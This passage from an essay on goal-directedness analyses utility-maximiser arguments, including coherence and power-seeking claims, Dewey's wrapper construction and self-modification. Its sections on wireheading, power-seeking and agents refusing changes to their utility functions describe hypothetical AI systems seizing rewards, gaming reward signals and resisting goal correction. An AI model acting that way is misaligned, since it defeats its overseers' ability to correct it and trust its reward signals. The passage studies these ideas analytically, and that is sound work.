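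Orseau and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that if the observer penalises devices for their running time but doesn't penalise agents for planning, "everything may look like an agent". They suggest doubling the penalty on goals by giving a utility function of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−2ℓ). For the robot in the 32 × 32 room, this adds 10 bits to the penalty on the charger goal and more than 2,000 to the penalty on the wrapper's function. Doubling would exclude the wrapper in most cases, but the theory of description length doesn't require it, and Orseau and colleagues offer it as one way to get sensible answers.

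### When the planner is unknown as well

Orseau and colleagues assume that agents act well apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong asked whether an observer who knew everything a person would do could work out both what she wants and how well she pursues it.

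A person's policy can be split into two parts. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with her policy π if p(R) = π.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. One might hope to exclude such planners by choosing the compatible pair with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. But Mindermann and Armstrong show that three degenerate pairs always come close to the minimum:

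- a reward of 0 for everything, with a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is;
- a reward of 1 for the action π takes and 0 for all others, with a *greedy* planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- a reward of −1 for the action π takes and 0 for all others, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The pair with the greedy planner is Tyler's wrapper, whose last line is the planner.

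The three degenerate pairs are simple because a short program can build any of them from the simplest compatible pair. The program runs that pair's planner on its reward function, which produces π, and then turns π into the degenerate pair. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a constant number of bits longer than the simplest pair. The constant depends on the programming language. An invented language could give a sensible pair the code "0" and every other pair an enormous code, so Mindermann and Armstrong limit the claim to languages that can express these basic steps briefly.

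Sensible pairs of planner and preferences have a similar problem. Suppose the best account of a gardener is that she wants healthy plants but waters them too much when she is anxious. On another account, she wants dead plants, and her planner reverses every preference before acting on it. The second account predicts the same behaviour and is only a couple of minus signs longer, but a machine that used it to try to help her would kill her plants.

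Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that a sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how much of each choice is a mistake. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to separate the size of this bias from how much each person wanted the goods, although the policy contains only the prices. It also has to explain why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change her mind after hearing an argument.

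The paper presents this part as a conjecture, and it is the weaker half of the argument. A critic on LessWrong objected that a description can contain more information than what it produces and still be shorter. For example, a program that prints a million digits of the square root of 2 is far shorter than the digits, even though it contains a method for finding square roots, which the digits don't state. If human behaviour really comes from wants and a flawed planner, then describing it as that pair could be the shortest description of all. The critic added that the history of the universe can also be split into laws and initial conditions in degenerate ways, such as writing the entire history into the laws, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide in physics.

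This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't affect the proofs. Even if the sensible pair is the shortest, the wrapper and the gardener who wants dead plants are each longer only by a constant. An observer who relied on length alone would have to give all three substantial probability.

*Agents and Devices* avoids much of this problem by fixing the planner in advance, so its observer can't consider a planner that ignores or reverses rewards. Fixing the planner doesn't rule out the wrapper's reward function, because a good planner also takes the action that scores 1. The paper rules it out only by limiting the observer to a short list of goals.

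If the observer fixes the planner, her verdict can depend on what she assumes about how agents pursue goals. In one of the grid-world paths, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to another. Devices score 64.49 on this path and agents that keep a single goal score 92.14. Lower scores are better, so the observer would call the triangle a device. If she also allows agents that sometimes change their goals, the agents' score improves to 30.30 and she would call it an agent.

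Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people who judge what others want must share *normative assumptions*, which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. One example would be the assumption that a gardener's reward function doesn't simply reward whatever she does. Their theorem concerns an observer who sees only behaviour. A programmer who can open O and run causal tests on its code has other evidence.

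### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of how much better a utility function predicts a system's behaviour than guessing does. The measure does not penalise a utility function for being long.

For a single decision, the measure predicts that the system will take action *d* in situation *s* with a probability proportional to exp(β × E[U | d, s]), where E[U | d, s] is the action's expected utility. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β increases, the best action gets nearly all the probability. Among all the ways of choosing that achieve a given expected utility, this one is the most random, so the prediction assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does. *Entropy* is the technical measure of randomness, which gives the method its name, maximum-entropy goal-directedness,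 or MEG. If there are *n* possible actions and the system's policy is π,

MEG(π) = the highest average, over all values of β, of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/n)

For several decisions, one plans with a multi-step version of the same rule and adds up the terms. MEG is 0 if the utility function predicts no better than guessing, and is at most ln *n* per decision.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best value of β is ln 2, which predicts the 80% exactly. The average log probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random would give ln ½ = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out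 that one could instead give the mouse that runs away a negative score.

If nobody knows what the system's utility function might be, one chooses some variables and takes the highest MEG over all utility functions of those variables. In a simple case, the garden controller makes a single decision, its actions again have fixed effects on the soil, and dry and wet soil are equally likely beforehand.

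First, restrict the utility functions to the state of the soil afterwards. Only the difference between the utilities of wet and dry soil affects the predictions, so let *z* be exp(β × that difference). On dry soil, one action leads to wet soil and two lead to dry soil, so the predicted probability of watering is z/(z + 2). On wet soil, two actions lead to wet soil and one leads to dry soil, so the predicted probability of draining is 1/(2z + 1). The average log probability is

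½ ln [ z / ((z + 2)(2z + 1)) ]

This is highest when *z* is 1, where it equals ½ ln(1/9) = −ln 3. Guessing among three actions gives the same number, so MEG is 0.

Now remove the restriction and allow any function of the reading and the action together. The wrapper's function is then available. With a very large β, it predicts every action with near certainty, so MEG approaches ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum. The same calculation for some other controllers gives these results:

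| Controller | Functions of the soil afterwards | Functions of the reading and the action |
|---|---|---|
| Waters dry soil and drains wet soil | 0 | 1.10 |
| Waters dry soil and leaves wet soil alone | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Always waters | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Picks one of the three actions at random | 0 | 0 |

The unrestricted column separates only the random controller from the rest. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions if the set of utility functions is rich enough. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would be uninformative. They solve this by leaving the system's actions out of the chosen variables, which limits the utility function's domain rather than its length. They mention penalising complex functions as an alternative.

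MEG also differs from *Agents and Devices* in how it treats a controller that always waters, such as a tap stuck open. MEG scores the tap as highly as a controller that waters only when the soil is dry. It compares a utility function with random guessing, and a preference for wet soil predicts the tap much better than guessing does. *Agents and Devices* compares goals with reactive rules, and hardly any rule is shorter than "always water".

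MacDermott and colleagues also tried MEG in a 4 × 10 grid world, where a simulated agent has to reach a goal in one corner while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. When they made the agent act at random more often, its MEG fell towards 0. They then enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy for each size. MEG with respect to the true reward fell as the task became easier, because success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that reward. But when they used a neural network to search for the most predictive utility function over states, MEG stayed high. The best policy went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like the policy of an agent whose goal was only those squares.

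### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively

The neural network had found a narrower goal than the one the policy was built for. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, treats this kind of ambiguity as a general problem. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a wide margin. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that distinguishing a goal from a more specific version of it requires precise definitions of both, and that such definitions are impractical outside toy examples.

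They also object that behavioural measures confuse having a goal with being able to pursue it. If there is no cheese in the grid, an agent that wants cheese can do no better than wander at random. A stone that wants cheese but can't move also has no way to get it. Both get a MEG of 0, the same score as a system that wants nothing.

A second mouse complicates the calculation further. If each mouse's choice depends on the other's, the diagram of causes contains a loop, and the standard calculation no longer applies. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the observer must assume that the mice are either cooperating or competing, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

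They also don't think that looking inside the system solves the problem. Different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and a goal may depend partly on the outside world. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese even though nothing in its brain represents cheese. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They would prefer researchers to run realistic simulations with many agents and watch how goal-directed behaviour develops.

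Most of these observations are right, but a measurement can depend on which question the observer asks without depending on her opinion. Anyone who scores the garden controller by the soil afterwards, under the same assumptions, will get 0. Similarly, a car's speed depends on whether it is measured from the road or from a passing train, but observers measuring from the same place will agree on it.

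*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, makes a similar reply. It accepts that attributing a goal involves interpretation, but says that a measure such as MEG makes the interpretation explicit because its candidate utility functions are specified. It also accepts that a high score means only that the behaviour is close to maximising *some* function, not that the function is the agent's own. This weaker reading is enough for the paper's argument, but not for Tyler's claim about A.

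Experiments can answer many of the questions about cheese. An experimenter can swap the cheese for another kind, or feed the mouse first, and see whether it still runs. She can rule out the more specific goals that would change her predictions, though not every more specific goal.

A more practical concern is confusing goals with abilities. Arghal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's moves were less accurate and more random on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles. After they controlled for both, distance from the goal had a significant effect only on the larger grids. A purely behavioural score would also fall on the harder grids, but the drop would more likely reflect poor navigation than a weaker preference for reaching the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that could help. It measures the abilities that a task requires, then compares the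 system's performance with the best it could do with those abilities.

The experiment with 1,000 networks is weaker evidence than the rest of their case. In it, a classifier couldn't identify a task from raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues studied activations and had some success.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept these measures as practical tools if users state their assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings. Anyone who reported a score of 1.10 for the garden controller would then have to add that the utility function was allowed to depend on the controller's own actions.

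## What calling every agent a utility maximiser predicts

Dewey's proof shows that every agent has an O-maximiser form, so knowing only that a machine is an O-maximiser doesn't tell us what it will do. Yet many writers on AI risk expect advanced AI to maximise expected utility, and therefore to gather power and resist changes to its goals. These claims can't both be right if "utility maximiser" means the same thing in each.

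### Reward maximisers and O-maximisers

Dewey argued that very intelligent reward maximisers would behave badly by taking control of their own rewards. Suppose a gardener presses a button to give her controller a point whenever she finds the bed in good order. If the controller were a clever enough reward maximiser, it would realise that it could get more points by jamming the button down than by tending the bed. AI researchers call this *wireheading*.

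Dewey thought O-maximisers would treat their motivation differently. An O-maximiser chooses futures that score highly by its present utility function, which may not be the futures in which it will later give high scores. If its function gives high scores to futures with healthy plants, it has no reason to rewrite the function to score everything highly, because that wouldn't make the plants any healthier.

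In the newsgroup thread that Tyler opened, Welch objected that someone has to build these machines, and that the hardware calculating the utilities is then part of the world, so an intelligent agent can alter it like anything else. Tyler thought putting the scoring part inside the agent made some difference, because a designer could then build the goal in, whereas an agent that receives rewards has to work out the goal from them. But he still expected such systems to wirehead unless designers took special care. He also worried about counterfeit utility; for example, a machine meant to maximise temperature might maximise its thermometer's reading instead.

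Dewey was right that being able to alter the scoring hardware isn't a reason to alter it. But his proof weakens the general contrast, because the machine that jams the button also has an O-maximiser form. Its utility function could count the points it receives. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes such a function, which is highest in states where a delusion keeps the agent's perceived reward at its maximum. An agent with that function would deceive itself while maximising its present utilities. Dewey did say that an O-maximiser was unlikely to alter its function unless the function valued doing so. With that condition, his claim is about particular utility functions, and O-maximisers in general still have no characteristic behaviour.

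Dewey's appendix would also apply to O-maximisers if, as Hibbard claimed, every O-maximiser could be rewritten as a reward maximiser. Dewey's reply to Hibbard is enough to answer this argument, since an agent can't seize a reward button that doesn't exist. Tyler's method of training a reward maximiser to do almost anything doesn't refute the appendix, because it requires a trainer who controls everything the agent remembers about rewards, and the appendix is about an agent that has found a way around its trainer.

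### From sure losses to seeking power

The argument that advanced AI will seek power often goes roughly like this:

1. If an agent's preferences don't fit expected utility theory, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Designers and competition will remove this weakness from advanced AI.
3. So advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.
4. Expected utility maximisers gather power, avoid being shut down and protect their goals, because these things help with almost any goal.
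5. So advanced AI will do these things.

The philosopher Adam Bales examines the first three steps using cases like this one. An agent starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana. It pays another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for the apple. It now has the apple again but is three pence poorer.

The wrapper is relevant to the move from step 3 to step 4. In the as-if sense, step 3 is true of every agent, including BartlebyBot, the robot that refuses everything. But BartlebyBot would refuse unlimited power too, so step 4 is false if it also uses "expected utility maximisers" in the as-if sense. Step 4 is plausible only for agents whose utilities concern something that power could help them get, and steps 1 to 3 don't establish that advanced AI will have utilities like that.

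Bales makes the same criticism with the fruit example. The agent's behaviour is consistent with expected utility theory if it values a banana most at the first swap, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third. Any other behaviour can be explained in the same way. He concludes that "this AI will act as if it maximises expected utility" is uninformative until someone limits the utilities it might have. Research on present training methods could provide limits, and so could an argument that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. But most of the predictions would then come from those limits, and Bales wonders how much expected utility theory would add.

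Bales also doubts steps 1 and 2. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a certain outcome, however small the chance. That may be foolish, but it isn't a sure loss, and he finds no argument in the literature that it leads to one. On step 2, company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences, yet companies survive fierce competition. Most real swindles depend on lies or threats, and consistent preferences don't protect against those.

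Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, objects to step 1 by arguing that an agent's preferences can have gaps. A woman might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. If she had been exactly indifferent, she would now prefer the egg with the dollar. This gap violates completeness, so no utility function represents her preferences. But she can avoid sure losses by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down.

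This is consistent with Dewey's proof, which finds a utility function for every agent, because Thornley is discussing the agent's preferences and Dewey's proof applies only to her actions. Step 1 is a substantial claim only if it is about preferences, and the wrapper can't support that claim because the wrapper works whatever her preferences are.

### The twitching robot

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) uses the wrapper's scoring rule against the same argument. Its examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both maximise expected utility by this rule, but neither seems to be trying to achieve anything. It's hard to see how anyone could exploit the twitching robot, since there is nothing it wants to keep.

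Shah points out that restricting the argument to intelligent machines doesn't exclude the twitching robot, which could contain an excellent model of the world that never affects its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but anyone who relies on this is inferring goals partly from what people choose to build, not from intelligence alone. He also notes that Steve Omohundro's influential paper on the "basic drives" of AI defines an AI as a system with goals. Omohundro argues from goals to utility maximisation, so his paper can't be used to show that utility maximisation leads to goals.

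Shah expects an AI with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. The wrapper is an exception, because it gives a robot that only twitches an explicit utility function that is about as simple as possible.

He also addresses the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be disastrous. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, someone could wrongly give a 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe. The function would be slightly wrong, but no catastrophe would follow.

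The garden controller's whole-history version is even less sensitive to such mistakes. Suppose both soil readings are always possible and a programmer enters one of its 216 utilities wrongly.

- If she enters a 1 that should be a 0, copying A still earns 1 for certain. Aiming for the extra history would earn 1 only if the right readings came up, so the controller still copies A.
- If she enters a 0 that should be a 1, copying A might fail to earn the 1, but every other action earns nothing. The controller still copies A.

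The wetness planner is much more sensitive to errors in its utility function. If its programmer rewards wet *readings* when she meant to reward wet *soil*, and the planner can move its sensor, it may leave the sensor in a glass of water and let the plants die. It is therefore reasonable to worry about slightly wrong utility functions when they reward a result, because a planner can pursue that result in ways nobody expected.

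### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could come from some utility function, but thinks that Shah's argument proves less than people suppose. Some behaviours may still be more likely than others. If pressure towards consistent preferences makes some kinds of behaviour more common, knowing about that pressure can help to predict what advanced AI will do, even if it rules nothing out.

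She also argues that an agent can look consistent from the outside even if its preferences conflict. Two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Likewise, a wrapper could assign a utility of 1 to every twitch of a creature whose real preferences conflict, but the creature will probably start to behave differently if it notices the conflict and can change itself.

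Her more realistic case is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less access to the gym than she had for $5. A utility function could reward exactly this sequence of purchases. But if the program really wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to correct itself.

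Grace expects such corrections to make agents more goal-directed on average, and rarely to end in twitching. Suppose an agent trades red balls for blue ones at rates that vary between ten and fifteen blue balls per red one. It is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to come to value a particular sequence of trades. With a fixed rate, it would waste less and so pursue balls more effectively.

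This is a good reply to anyone who uses Shah's construction to argue that consistency is irrelevant to prediction. But, as Grace recognises, it applies only to agents that have preferences apart from what they do. The garden controller has no such preferences that could conflict, so nothing pushes it to reform. Wrapping the gym program wouldn't help it reform either, because the wrapper would give each purchase a 1 in turn, and those scores would never show the conflict in the copy underneath. The owner would still have a reason to replace the program, but she would learn of it from her bank statement rather than from the scores.

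Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. People still make the inconsistent choices Allais described after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, although designers may be able to improve machines much faster.

### Which utilities lead to power

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* states openly the assumptions that step 4 needs. An agent in his model moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and its utility function assigns values only to final outcomes. Earlier theorems about power-seeking mostly assumed that agents add up rewards over time, which his model doesn't require. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws the utility function at random, under three conditions:

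- No outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility.
- Every range of possible utilities has some chance of coming up.
- The chance that all outcomes have the same utility is zero.

Power in this model is the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one option allows everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to take the first. If the first option widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it.

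The role of the outcomes is clearer in the case of a robot that chooses the left or right cupboard and then presses the top or bottom button inside. Both buttons on the left release rose seeds. On the right, the top button releases rose seeds and the bottom one releases bean seeds.

If the robot's random utilities are about seeds, it prefers beans with probability ½, and then it must go right. Otherwise it prefers roses, which it can get from either cupboard, so it tosses a coin. It goes right with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾.

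Now suppose its random utilities are about its own movements. There are four possible sequences, two in each cupboard, and each is equally likely to be its favourite, so it goes right with probability ½. The right-hand cupboard still offers more, but a robot that cares only about which buttons it presses gains nothing from that.

Agents tend to keep their options open because they care about results that more than one action can produce. The wrapper O's utilities instead depend on matching A's actions, so they aren't random, and O always goes left if A does.

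Tarsney briefly considers agents that care about their own actions as well as results. He grants that a strong enough aversion to seeking power could outweigh power's usefulness. But he thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so power's usefulness might still make such agents lean towards it on balance. That seems reasonable for these agents, but power isn't useful to a wrapper, so the reasoning doesn't apply to one.

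Even for agents that care only about outcomes, the prediction is sometimes too weak to show which option they would choose. Suppose an agent must choose between two powers over three outcomes. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the others at a probability of ½ each. The second lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 from the first power and 0.8 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which power a random agent would take. Tarsney thinks the prediction is more useful when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost any utility function over outcomes would favour that.

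Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a different step. Power may help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone until humanity loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A defender of the argument can put those scruples into his utility function and correctly say that he still maximises it, but then she can't predict a robbery from the fact that he is a maximiser. She would also need to know that his scruples are weak.

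Thorstad thinks language models understand human values well enough to make extreme failures less likely. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is some evidence that the model understands the objection, but a chat answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools and a difficult task.

Researchers can also try to measure an AI's utilities instead of assuming them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a Boston museum, and compared their answers with utilities measured separately. The largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. This result is informative because the score could have been much lower, whereas a wrapper whose utilities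 came from the same answers would always score 100%.

### Would a wrapper protect its utility function?

Step 4 also predicts that a maximiser will protect its goals. If an agent wants healthy plants and someone offers to make it want dead ones, it should refuse, because accepting would probably lead to dead plants.

The label-after version doesn't reason this way. If A refuses the offer, O refuses too. O's utility function then survives, but only because A refused, and A may have no utility function to protect.

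Suppose instead that A accepts every offer, and an engineer offers to run a tool that replaces any utility function it finds in the machine with one that rewards only draining. A has no utility function, so the tool finds nothing and A keeps watering dry soil. O also accepts, but the tool finds and rewrites its scoring lines, and from then on O drains dry soil. The two machines have had the same history but now act differently.

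Dewey's proof assumes that this can't happen, because in his framework the environment affects an agent only through its observations. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) say that any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following it, but they claim this only for "the standard no-modification case". In their own model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. An agent can also change these by accident, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer.

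A planner can think ahead about the engineer's offer, so its choice depends on how it evaluates the future. The repaired whole-history version, for example, gets one point for each step on which it matches A. It has the offer now and ten more steps in the garden. Whatever it does, the soil is equally likely to be dry or wet at each step. If the tool runs, the planner will drain at every step and match A on about half of them.

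| How the planner evaluates the offer | Accept | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the change and uses its present utilities | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 10 = 10 | Refuse |
| Ignores the change | 1 + 10 = 11 | 0 + 10 = 10 | Accept |
| Foresees the change and scores later steps by the utilities it will have then | 1 + 10 = 11 | 0 + 10 = 10 | Accept |

None of the three planners always behaves as A does. The first refuses, to protect its utility function, while A accepts. The other two also accept, but afterwards they behave differently from A on dry soil.

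Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of modification and judges them by its present utilities. They give the example of a chess-playing agent that fails this condition, finding a bug in its text interface and using it to set its own utility to 1 forever. So even an explicit maximiser that plans ahead won't automatically protect its goals.

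In their model, you can't assign utility to the modification itself, so the planner would get no point for accepting. The first planner would still refuse, by 10 to 5, but the other two would be indifferent. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes, as Omohundro does, that an agent won't choose to modify its utility function. But Everitt and colleagues point out that his proof shows only that *some* optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which allows for ties like these. They prove that for an agent like the first planner, every optimal policy leaves it essentially unmodified.

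Dewey's original all-or-nothing function gives a different result again. Refusing the tool would be a mismatch with A, so it would guarantee a utility of 0. If the planner accepts, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the soil will be wet on all ten remaining steps, and draining every time would then match A perfectly. Judging by its present utilities, the planner therefore accepts the tool, even though it foresees that the tool will destroy its utility function.
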